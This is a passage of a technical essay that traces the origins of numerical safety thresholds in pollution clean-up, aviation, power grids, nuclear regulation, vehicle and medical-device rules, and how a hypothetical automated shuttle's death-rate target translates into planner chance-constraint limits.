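This history depends heavily on Kelly, who argues throughout that clean-up standards cost too much. She is the only source for Mantel's remark about the hat. Dini retold the story for metal finishers in *One in a Million* (2000), but he took it from a later article that Kelly co-wrote, so his account doesn't confirm it independently. The 1961 article and the two FDA notices are public, so anyone can check them. Kelly's survey is weaker evidence because it shows only that officials in 1991 didn't know the reason for 1e-6. The people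 who changed the figure before 1977 may have had one.

The number is also easy to copy wrongly because it is a lifetime risk. Spread over 70 years, 1e-6 is about 1.4e-8 a year, whereas HSE's "broadly acceptable" line of one in a million is a yearly risk of death. If the shuttle operator counted deaths instead of cancers, the lifetime figure would give a threshold of 2.4e-10 deaths per operating hour, and HSE's line would give 1.7e-8. An operator who wrote only "one in a million" could mean either threshold, and they differ by a factor of 70.

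### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft engineers usually aim for a probability of at most 1e-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. Two reconstructions lead to this number, one from the accident record and one from the hours a fleet flies in its lifetime.

| Step | Accident record | Fleet lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1e-6 severe accidents per hour | 100 aircraft × 3,000 hours × 33 years ≈ 1e7 hours |
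| Total for all systems | A tenth of accidents: 1e-7 per hour | One catastrophe per fleet lifetime: 1e-7 per hour |
| Number of failure conditions | 100 | 10 subsystems × 10 failures = 100 |
| Limit for each | 1e-9 per hour | 1e-9 per hour |

The first reconstruction comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an official circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the circular, the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of these accidents, so they wanted the chance of a severe accident from all system failures combined to stay below 1e-7 per flight hour. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave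 each an equal share of the limit.

The accident record determines the result less than this arithmetic suggests. An article in Vertical, a helicopter magazine, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is 4e-7, but the article sets the target at 1e-7 because the aim was to improve on the record. The FAA's target is the same even though its starting rate is a quarter as high, so the result also depended on someone's judgement about how much to improve.

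The figure of 100 failure conditions has even less support. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains in its account of the criteria that it was an arbitrary assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each at 1e-9, would have a total of 1e-6, the entire accident rate that the Concorde calculation started from.

The second reconstruction starts from the aim that no given failure should be expected during the life of the fleet. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned web article, expresses a similar aim as a chance below 1 in 100 that a given failure condition causes a catastrophe in ten million flight hours. If p is the probability per flight hour, then 10⁷ × p < 10⁻², so p < 10⁻⁹.

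That is less strict than it sounds. Each condition has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the life of the fleet, so with 100 conditions we should expect one catastrophe, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. The shuttle target likewise allows one expected death in 33 years for a fleet of the same size.

The two reconstructions give different limits when circumstances change. If a fleet had 5,000 aircraft instead of 100, each condition would need a limit of 2e-11 per hour to keep the expected number of catastrophes in the fleet's life at one. The argument from the accident record would leave the limit at 1e-9, because it doesn't depend on fleet size. If the accident rate fell tenfold, that argument would lower the limit to 1e-10, while the argument from fleet size would leave it unchanged. An engineer who has only the number 1e-9 can't tell which of these changes should affect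 it.

For many years the FAA's own guidance did little to explain the numbers. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) described its probability ranges as goals, meant to reduce disagreement about terms such as "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (1988) added that the criteria drew on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents and had become "commonly-accepted", but it gave no arithmetic. MathPages complains that neither circular had any supporting rationale and that industry and regulators interpreted them differently. The complaint about rationale is slightly unfair to the 1988 version, which at least identifies the type of evidence.

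The FAA says in its 2024 circular that it kept the old values because service experience shows that aircraft designed under this guidance are acceptably safe. That is a decent reason, but it supports the guidance as a whole, not 1e-9 alone. The guidance also includes a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Aircraft might have been just as safe with that rule and a limit of 1e-8.

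Someone who copies the number can easily leave out the rest of the scheme it came from. The FAA warned in 1988 that its methods didn't directly apply to software, because it isn't feasible to assess how many errors remain after testing. The shuttle's pedestrian detector is software, and a single miss can kill. If the operator gave the detector a limit of 1e-9 "as in aviation", the number would come from a scheme that handled software by other means.

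### One day in ten years

American power companies build more generating capacity than they expect to need, in case plants break down or demand is unusually high. According to *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011), they had for decades based these reserves mainly, if not entirely, on a standard of one day of shortage in ten years. Reserve plants are expensive, so the choice of standard affects customers' electricity bills.

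Its origin is easier to trace than that of the other two numbers, because two power engineers went through the early literature paper by paper. Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, start with a 1947 conference in Chicago, where four papers proposed using probability theory to plan reserves. None set a standard. One suggested that a shortage every 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. Another, by Loane and Watchorn, gave an acceptable range of one day in 27 years to one day in 88 years, and implied that one day in 8.66 years would perhaps be undesirable. All the authors wrote that the level should depend on personal judgement and local conditions.

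Three years later, Watchorn wrote that "it is believed" that one day in 8 to 10 years was a reasonable level, and he used 8.66 years in his worked example. He gave no reason. In another discussion that year he called one day in ten years "both reasonable and adequate" and cited three of his papers in support. Billinton and Chu found no explanation in any of the three.

Watchorn may have changed his mind because his 1950 figure accounted for errors in forecasting demand. Counting these errors raises the calculated risk of the same power system, so if the 1947 figures left them out, the 1950 limit could have required just as much reserve capacity even though it looks looser. The number would then be valid only for calculations that count the same things.

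Other engineers were still using different values in the early 1950s. Calabrese thought one day in 50 years should be satisfactory, and Steinberg used one day in 7 years as an example. Stranrud used one day in 14.6 years while advising companies to weigh the cost of reserves against the consequences of cutting off customers. In 1957 Kirchmayer and colleagues planned for one day in ten years but wanted a better standard that would make this trade-off. Watchorn replied that one day in ten years already came fairly close to such a standard, again without showing a calculation.

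From about 1958, nearly every relevant paper used one day in ten years. In 1960 Watchorn called it a generally accepted standard, although he thought the possible savings might justify breaking with tradition. By 1964 he was quoting it without qualification. One engineer's belief had become a tradition in about ten years, and the record contains no argument for the standard at any stage.

Planners disagree about what the one-day-in-ten-years standard means, and there is no written reason for the original figure to help settle which meaning was intended. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), from WECC, which oversees the grid in western North America, explains that planners often average the standard to 2.4 hours of risk a year. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Resource Adequacy* advises against such conversions. If every shortage lasts three hours, one day in ten years allows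 one shortage per decade, while 2.4 hours a year allows eight.

The standard also ignores the size of a shortage, so a brief cut to one suburb can count the same as a blackout across a state. A contributor to Energy Central, a power industry website, first published this objection in 2001. Trade articles collected under Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1-in-10 standard* discuss whether the standard is still useful and describe it as highly conservative for calculating reserves.

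Planners could choose a reserve on better grounds once researchers had asked customers what outages cost them. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro used such survey data to compare reserves of 18% to 38%. Billinton and Chu report that the total cost, including the cost of outages to customers, changed little over a range of reliability levels near the minimum. The planners chose the more reliable end of that range because too little reserve costs much more than too much. The shuttle cost formula has the same asymmetry. Because total cost changes so little near the minimum, a copied number may be nearly right, but nobody can know this without doing the calculation.

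### Thresholds with a public record

Nuclear regulators have left a better record of how they chose their threshold. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began defining how safe reactors should be. It published proposals for comment, tested a version for two years from 1983, and issued its final policy in 1986. Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of accidental death or the risk of death from cancer for an average person living nearby.

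The commission chose 0.1% as a judgement of what would count as an insignificant addition to the risks people already face, and didn't derive it from anything more basic. Still, a reader can see what the percentage refers to and work out the consequences. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5e-4 a year, so the goal for accidents was about 5e-7 a year. Applied to the 5,000 residents along the shuttle routes, that goal would give a threshold of 8.3e-9 deaths per operating hour, which is twelve times stricter than the operator's target. If the operator thinks this is too strict for a bus service, it can explain why, for instance because residents benefit more directly from a shuttle than from a reactor.

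The British tolerability bands that the shuttle operator used earlier come from guidance that HSE published in 1988 and revised in 1992 after consultation. Frank Layfield had recommended such guidance in his report on the public inquiry he led from 1983 to 1985 into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. He wanted HSE to set out the levels of risk that are tolerable for workers and the public.

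Other people can test or correct the reasoning behind a threshold only if whoever set it published that reasoning instead of just writing "it is believed". Lewis was able to test the reasoning behind HSE's limit for workers, and Eijgenraam was able to correct van Dantzig's flood formula.

A call for comments doesn't always start such a debate. The FDA asked for comments in 1973, but its notice concerned laboratory methods for detecting drug residues in meat, and readers could hardly have guessed that regulators would later apply its number to the clean-up of hazardous waste. In the nuclear cases, the public already knew what was at stake from an accident and a contested building project.

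### How the reasons get lost

One explanation for the missing reasons, suggested by the history of 1e-6, is that people start using screening levels as limits. A limit needs a much stronger justification than a screening level, because a risk above a limit can stop a project, while a risk above a screening level only gets a closer look. People who start using a screening level as a limit may not notice that the stronger justification never existed. A former FDA lawyer told Kelly that people had repeated 1e-6 so often that it took on the stature of firm policy.

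The evidence for this is documentary, but it comes mainly from her account of one number. The explanation doesn't fit the figure of one day in ten years, which was a proposed standard from 1950 onwards. It partly fits aviation's 1e-9. The FAA still cautions that its values are aids to judgement and not goals for the accident rate, which suggests that some people read them as goals.

The confusion can also make a system less safe. Suppose the shuttle engineers decide not to analyse any hazard they estimate at below 1e-9 deaths per hour. This is sensible for setting priorities. But if the service has 200 such hazards and a later reviewer treats each one as acceptable, together they could approach 2e-7, which is twice the target for the whole service.

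Another explanation is that theorists explain how to calculate a risk but leave the tolerable level to users, who have no method for choosing it and copy the figure from a theorist's example. The documentary evidence is strongest for the power grid. *Early Evolution of LOLP* (Billinton and Chu, 2015) covers the same progression from a concept to a number that the industry has accepted as a standard for over 50 years. Mantel and Bryan also needed a figure only to discuss something else.

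The theorists were right to leave the choice open, since it depends on local costs and on what people will tolerate, but they could have labeled their example values more clearly. Machine learning papers carry the same risk, because they often leave the error rate to the user but have to pick some value for their experiments. An operator who finds 0.05 in ten papers has found a convention. If those papers copied the value from one another, together they support it no more than a single paper would.

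Fear of lawsuits and public anger could also explain why the reasons are missing. A company that writes down how many deaths it will tolerate, and what it would cost to prevent them, creates evidence that could be used against it in court. People also react badly to such trade-offs in experiments. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes one in which people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital money. They condemned him for choosing the money, and even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he had deliberated for a long time first.

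In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how several hundred adults eligible for jury service judged companies' safety decisions. They tended to punish a company more harshly if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives the measure would save. Putting a higher value on each life didn't protect the company and tended to raise the damages.

These experiments make the fear reasonable, but the idea that it explains why safety documents lack reasons is conjecture. The electricity standard counts against fear as a general explanation, because its reasons are missing too, even though it limits shortages rather than deaths. Nuclear regulators published limits on deaths and defended them, although they have less to fear from a jury than a company does.

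Leaving out the reason may not protect the operator much. Suppose the operator rejects the sensor that costs 60,000 a year and would prevent 0.015 deaths a year. A lawyer can divide the cost by the deaths prevented and tell the jury that the company refused to spend 4 million to save a life. Without a written reason, the operator can't show that it considered the decision carefully or that the council had agreed to the value it used.

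Document templates may also contribute. The FAA tells applicants to justify the assumptions, data sources and techniques behind an estimate that a failure is extremely improbable. It doesn't ask them to justify the 1e-9 limit, because the FAA supplies that figure. This works while a regulator backs the limit. If a company reuses the format for a system with no regulatory limit, an engineer can complete every part without explaining where the chosen limit came from. Hawkins's insulin pump example, which defines "adequately safe" in a side note, shows how easily this happens.

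The documents show only what writers had to fill in, so whether this explains the missing reasons is again conjecture. The review by Lee and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it covered research on safety cases, not companies' own cases, which could be better or worse. A fairer test would be to count how many real safety cases justify their limits, and compare those that followed a template with a space for the reason to those that didn't.

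It may also matter that people rarely notice when a threshold is too strict. A limit that is too lax eventually causes accidents, which someone investigates, while one that is too strict raises bills, which people can easily put down to the general cost of safety. Kelly wrote when clean-up costs had reached billions of dollars, and the critics of the electricity standard were concerned with the cost of reserves. These two cases suggest the pattern but can't establish it. If it holds, the shuttle operator shouldn't take a long period without complaints as a sign that someone once had a good reason for the number.

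## What the rules for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft fix and leave open

Before choosing α, the shuttle operator needs to know whether a regulator has already set it. The laws for automated vehicles, medical devices and aircraft mostly use phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "extremely improbable". Numerical thresholds tend to be in footnotes and guidance, which leave developers free to argue for different values.

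### The EU's rules for automated vehicles

In the EU, the shuttles would need type approval, meaning a national authority approves the design before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the requirements for automated driving systems. A vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk". Risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to the GAMAB principle.

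A footnote gives 1e-7 fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when these systems enter the market. The Commission says it based this number on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, but it doesn't give the years, the number of deaths or the calculation. It also lets manufacturers use other metrics and methods if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

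*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), non-binding guidance from the Commission's research centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. The manufacturer defines the criterion, which can be qualitative, and has to justify how it follows from the data. On this reading, an authority can't reject a shuttle just because its target is looser than 1e-7, and the manufacturer needs more than the footnote to defend whatever target it chooses.

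A rough check suggests that the footnote's figure of 1e-7 is about the right size. The EU has around 20,000 road deaths a year. If its vehicles drive 3.5 trillion kilometres a year at an average of 40 km/h, they spend about 9e10 hours on the road, which gives 2.3e-7 deaths per hour. The footnote's figure would then be less than half the average risk, though a different average speed or mix of vehicles would change this. Without the Commission's own calculation, it is unclear whether 1e-7 is an average for some group of vehicles, a deliberate improvement on the average or a rounded number.

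The shuttle operator's target is looser than the footnote's indicative figure, although both are 1e-7 deaths per hour. The operator counts only pedestrian deaths, whereas the footnote's figure covers all deaths, including those of passengers and cyclists. If pedestrians make up half of the deaths, a service that just meets the operator's target causes 2e-7 deaths per hour in total, twice the indicative figure.

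Counting deaths per hour also favours slow vehicles. A limit of 1e-7 deaths per hour equals 6.7e-9 per kilometre at 15 km/h and 2e-9 at 50 km/h. A shuttle travelling at 15 km/h could therefore kill more than three times as many people per kilometre as a car travelling at 50 km/h and still meet the limit. Ciuffo and colleagues accept deaths per kilometre or per trip as alternatives, so the manufacturer can choose the unit as well as the number.

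The choice of comparable service matters even more. The guidance pairs shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis and automated trucks with ordinary trucks. The town's invented bus record gives 1e-6 deaths per hour, ten times the figure in the footnote. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider data on competent, careful drivers and on state-of-the-art technology, where such data exist, and both should lower the target. Where the data are poor, Ciuffo and colleagues suggest compensating with a more ambitious threshold, but they also allow expert judgement. The bus records contain so few deaths that the operator would depend heavily on judgement.

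The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the approach in its comments on the draft rules. It wanted criteria stricter than the current accident record, because the EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030 and automated vehicles should contribute to that. It also wanted the minimum safety level to include serious injuries. This seems right for a shuttle, since a slow vehicle may injure many pedestrians for each one it kills, and a limit on deaths alone wouldn't cover those injuries.

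### Exact requirements for single encounters

The regulation is much more precise about what a vehicle must do in particular situations. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

For pedestrians who step out and vehicles that cut in, the manufacturer can work out the shortest warning that the system must be able to handle. The required time to collision, in seconds, is

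t = v/(2b) + r + s/2,

where v is the closing speed, b the maximum deceleration, r the delay before braking starts and s the time that the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance divided by the speed, and the other two account for the distance covered before the brakes work fully.

Suppose a shuttle with standing passengers is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. For pedestrians, the regulation sets b at 6 metres per second squared, r at 0.1 seconds and s at 0.12 seconds. This gives 0.85 seconds, or about 7 metres at that speed. The shuttle must avoid a pedestrian who steps out farther ahead than that, if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

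An authority can check this on a test track, but passing doesn't show how often the shuttle would fail in service. The operator's target allows 30 failures a year across the fleet, and a few dozen passed tests can't distinguish that rate from 3,000 a year. The regulation therefore needs the overall criterion too. That criterion also covers situations nobody thought to list.

### Who sees the criterion

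The application for approval must include the acceptance criteria, the validation results with their uncertainty, and a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers keep confidential material themselves but must make it available for inspection. Once the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk is officially acceptable for market entry, although the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's lifetime.

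This arrangement lets one outsider challenge α, but not the people along the shuttle routes. A town council could make up for this by asking for the criterion and its justification before letting the service use its streets, since the regulation leaves member states free to regulate the safety of local transport services.

The expected number of deaths also depends on the size of the fleet. EU law has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022 under a small-series scheme that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 3,000 hours a year at a rate of 1e-7 deaths per hour, they would cause an expected 0.45 deaths a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated parking, for which it adds technical requirements. It leaves the annex with the 1e-7 footnote unchanged. If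 the Commission later lifts the limit for other uses too, 100,000 vehicles driving the same hours at the same rate could cause 30 deaths a year.

### The careful human driver in UN and British rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. The system can't modify itself by learning on the road, so people encounter the same version that authorities assess.

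The rules don't express this as a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the January draft relied on a safety case instead of "a single, bright-line performance metric". According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

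Leaving out the number makes sense because a parking system and a motorway truck endanger different people in different ways, and few countries have the data to set a separate limit for each. But it also allows two authorities to accept quite different levels of risk for the same kind of vehicle.

This disadvantage crosses borders. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries under a 1958 UN agreement accept each other's approvals without further checks. A lenient threshold that one authority accepts could therefore apply in all of them. The United States, Canada and China adopted the same rules under a 1998 UN agreement without mutual recognition, so they can still decide for themselves.

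Guidance on how to interpret the rules may narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft meant to harmonise how manufacturers and authorities apply the rules. Its drafters planned to submit it in September 2026. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption, but on 30 July the United Nations (2026) was still notifying countries of their right to object, which fits January 2027 better.

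Britain uses nearly the same comparison. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that make roads in Great Britain safer overall. Road safety might not improve even if the vehicles are that safe, for instance if cheap automated trips replace train journeys and add traffic. The Act doesn't set a death rate, but it makes an elected government responsible for the principles.

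A careful driver is a sensible standard, since few people would defend a robot that only matches an average that includes drunk drivers, but it is hard to measure. In the invented town, leaving out drunk, speeding and distracted drivers lowered the rate from 2e-7 to 1.1e-7 deaths per hour, and leaving out tired drivers as well would lower it further. Each exclusion requires an estimate of how many hours those people drive, which accident records don't contain. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that aggregate accident data don't clearly separate competent, careful drivers from the rest. An operator who claims to match a careful driver should therefore publish the exclusions along with the rate.

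### What the vehicle standards and Waymo add

International standards describe how to organise the safety work. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see in fog. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. None of them sets a tolerable death rate for a service like the shuttles. ISO 21448 suggests principles such as GAMAB, ALARP and MEM, but these gave the operator thresholds that differed by a factor of about a hundred.

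ISO 26262 does set numeric targets for random hardware failures. In its strictest class, the target for failures that could violate a safety goal is below 1e-8 per hour. Engineers can estimate such rates because they have long records of how often chips and sensors break. The target doesn't cover a detector that works exactly as built but still misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, which is the failure the shuttle operator worries about most.

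The rules leave the criterion to the developer, so the obvious place to look for it is in the developer's own publications. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the robotaxi company, starts from the same principle of avoiding unreasonable risk. Waymo commits to entering new environments only when its methods "support a determination of readiness". It then monitors whether the vehicles meet the metrics it used for the approval, but it states this commitment without giving values for those metrics.

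Waymo does publish crash data, so outsiders can compare its vehicles' record after release with that of human drivers. A published limit would also show what result would have made the company hold a release back, which even a good record can't show. Fear of lawsuits may lead a company to keep its limit private, but the shuttle operator could at least show its limit to the council.

### Medical devices

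ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves the level of acceptable risk to the manufacturer. It sets no universal level because devices and the situations in which people use them vary too much for one to be meaningful, and because acceptable risk also depends on local laws and values. A 1% chance of a serious complication might be tolerable for a heart pump that keeps a dying patient alive, but not for a thermometer.

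The manufacturer's top management must set a written policy for how the company establishes its criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. Each device then needs a written plan that contains its criteria, including one for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and explains how the company will judge the combined remaining risk.

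These documents go into a risk management file, which auditors and regulators can inspect. Doctors and patients normally see only the significant remaining risks, in the instructions and other papers that come with the device. They usually can't see the limit the company used to judge those risks. Requiring a policy is still valuable, because senior managers must write down how they will choose the limit before an engineer has a result to defend. The shuttle operator could adopt this requirement without a change in the law.

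For some devices, the performance goals are public. In 2018 the FDA, the US drug regulator, authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No doctor needs to interpret the images to decide whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The trial's goals were a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who test positive) of 85% and a specificity (the share of patients without it who test negative) of 82.5%.

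Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites and analysed results from 819 of them. The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%), exceeding the goals on both measures.

With 198 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. Anyone who reuses the 85% goal needs to know whether it applies to the observed rate or to the lower end of the interval, which is harder to meet.

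The trial report compares the system with ophthalmologists, who found between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that checked their direct examinations against the same kind of photographic standard. This is a good reason to accept a system that finds 85%, particularly for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination. But the comparison doesn't explain why the goal was 85% rather than 80% or 90%.

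The goals also don't limit harm directly. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. A system that exactly meets both goals would miss 15 of the 100 and refer about 158 healthy patients. How many of the 15 lose their sight depends on how fast the disease progresses and when they are next examined. If one in 50 did, the clinic could expect 0.3 cases of lost sight per 1,000 patients screened, and a regulator could compare that figure with the rate of sight loss without the system.

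For the same reason, the medical goal can't be used for a shuttle. The detector gets half of the shuttle's target, so it is allowed to miss at most 5e-6 of the pedestrians it encounters. The medical goal allows a 15% miss rate, which is 30,000 times higher. The retinopathy system can still be worth using because a missed patient often gets another examination, whereas the shuttle has only a second or two to detect a pedestrian.

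### Aircraft

American law requires a catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane to be "extremely improbable" but doesn't define this with a number. The number comes from the circular *System Design and Analysis*, which the FAA revised in August 2024. It has no legal force and describes one acceptable way of complying, so an applicant can propose another. The circular matches severity to probability as follows.

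| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1e-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1e-7 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1e-9 |

Each limit applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. By analogy, a shuttle failure that kills one pedestrian would be classed as hazardous, with a limit of 1e-7 per hour. The EU's indicative figure is also 1e-7 per hour, but it covers every death that the vehicle causes. A shuttle with 20 such failure conditions, each at the aviation limit, could cause 2e-6 deaths per hour if every failure were fatal, which is twenty times the EU figure.

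The law also has requirements that apply however low the estimated risk is. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If two failures together would cause one, and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden failure is already present must be at most 1 in 1,000. A backup camera on the shuttle that can break without anyone noticing poses the same problem, and the operator would do well to set the same kind of limit for it.

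In some cases the FAA doesn't require a probability. It exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also exempts some brake failures, but limits how much a single failure may lengthen the stopping distance. The agency considers this limit safe enough without an analysis of every circumstance in which the failure could occur.

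This seems a useful precedent for learned components, whose errors also depend on circumstances that are hard to list. If the operator can't estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians in snow, it could instead rely on a rule that people can check, such as keeping the shuttles off the road when it snows.

Aviation regulators haven't yet settled how to fit machine learning into this scheme. For conventional software, they rely on development assurance, which requires more rigorous design and testing as the consequences of an error get worse. As part of this method, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which proposes "learning assurance", with requirements for the training data, the training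 process and the evaluation of the model. The FAA's AI roadmap, published the same year, separates systems trained before service from those that continue to learn in operation. EASA began consulting on formal proposals in late 2025.

Neither 2024 document sets a separate limit on failure probability for learned components, looser or stricter. The existing limits still apply to the aircraft function that contains the component, and the open problem is what evidence could show that a learned component meets them.

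### The thresholds side by side

| Sector and rule | Number | Exposure unit | Who sets it | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: EU regulation | 1e-7 deaths, indicative | Hour of operation | Manufacturer, checked by the approval authority | EU accident data, without the calculation |
| Vehicles: UN rules | None | Left open | Manufacturer, checked by national authorities | Comparison with a competent and careful driver |
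| Vehicles: British Act | None | Left open | Ministers write the principles | Comparison with a careful and competent driver, and better road safety overall |
| Medical devices: ISO 14971 | None | Left to the manufacturer | Manufacturer | Devices and local values differ too much for one level |
| Medical devices: IDx-DR trial | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | Patient with or without the disease | Trial plan, which the drug regulator reviewed | Comparison with ophthalmologists, which doesn't yield the exact goals |
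| Aircraft: FAA circular | 1e-9 for each catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | FAA | Past accident rate, divided among an assumed 100 conditions |

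## Risk budgets, chance constraints and tail-risk measures

The thresholds for vehicles and aircraft are mostly stated in deaths or failures per hour, which the software that steers a shuttle can't use directly. Its planner compares possible paths and speeds several times a second and applies a chance constraint, rejecting any plan whose probability of breaking a safety condition, such as keeping clear of a pedestrian, is above ε. Someone has to work out which ε keeps deaths per hour below the target. Otherwise, the service can kill thousands of times as many people as the safety case allows, even if every plan satisfies the constraint.

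### From deaths per hour to a limit per encounter

Half of the operator's target gives planning violations a budget of B = 5e-8 deaths per hour. With n = 10 encounters an hour and a fraction q = 1/1,000 of violations fatal, the limit per encounter is

ε = B/(n·q) = 5e-8/(10 × 0.001) = 5e-6,

or one violation in 200,000 encounters.

Planning experiments commonly use an allowance of 0.05. If the shuttles used all of it, they would cause 0.05 × 10 × 0.001 = 5e-4 deaths per hour, which is 10,000 times the budget.

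A "violation" is often much milder than a collision. An ε of 0.05 would fit the budget if only one violation in ten million were fatal. This is conceivable if the planner tries to stay two metres from everyone and a typical violation means passing at 1.9 metres, but not if a violation means contact. The operator therefore has to estimate q, the probability that a violation is fatal, for the same event that the planner limits, and estimate it again when conditions change. If the shuttles drove faster and one violation in 100 became fatal, ε would have to fall to 5e-7 to meet the same target.

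Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, note that the risk of the planned paths is often far below the bound. But a planner that used only a hundredth of its allowance at ε = 0.05 would still exceed the shuttle budget a hundredfold, and the operator can't count on the unused allowance in a safety case without measuring it.

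### Dividing the limit among time steps

Many planners check a plan at short time steps and apply ε, the limit on the probability of a violation, to each step separately. If a ten-second encounter is divided into 50 independent steps, each with a violation probability of ε = 0.05, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If a violation at one step always meant a violation at all 50, the chance would be 5%.

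Boole's inequality gives a limit that holds however the steps are related. The chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

Adding up the violation probabilities for each step counts a run with two violations twice, so the sum can overestimate the probability of a violation during the encounter but never underestimate it. To keep that probability within 5e-6, the operator can allow 1e-7 at each of the 50 steps.

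This simple method is more cautious than necessary. If a single misjudgement of where a pedestrian is heading would cause a violation at every step, the true risk of the encounter would be 1e-7, one-fiftieth of what the operator meant to allow.

An equal split like this is called uniform risk allocation. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows how to waste less of the budget. It models each obstacle as a shape with flat faces, and a vehicle avoids the obstacle by being on the outer side of any one face. The paper proves that only one face per obstacle needs an allowance at each step. For a four-sided box around a pedestrian, a uniform split over 50 steps and four faces gives each face 2.5e-8 at each step, but giving the whole allowance to one face raises it to 1e-7 without raising the total.

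Optimised allocation gives more of the risk budget to the steps where it helps most. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) built a planner that varies the allowances because fixed, equal ones were too cautious. In the shuttle encounter, the pedestrian may be close for only five of the 50 steps. Each of those five could then be allowed a risk of nearly 1e-6, because the risk at the other 45 is negligible.

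This is sensible within one encounter, but moving risk between encounters changes who bears it. Ten encounters an hour at 5e-6 each add up to 5e-5 violations an hour. If the operator set only that hourly limit, the planner could use the whole allowance at the encounter where slowing down would cause the longest delay, perhaps at the busiest stop. The resident there meets a shuttle about 6,000 times a year. If each of those encounters used a full hour's allowance, planning violations alone would give that person a 3e-4 chance of death per year. This is three times HSE's limit for the public, yet the fleet as a whole would still meet its target. An operator who pools the budget should therefore keep a separate limit for each encounter.

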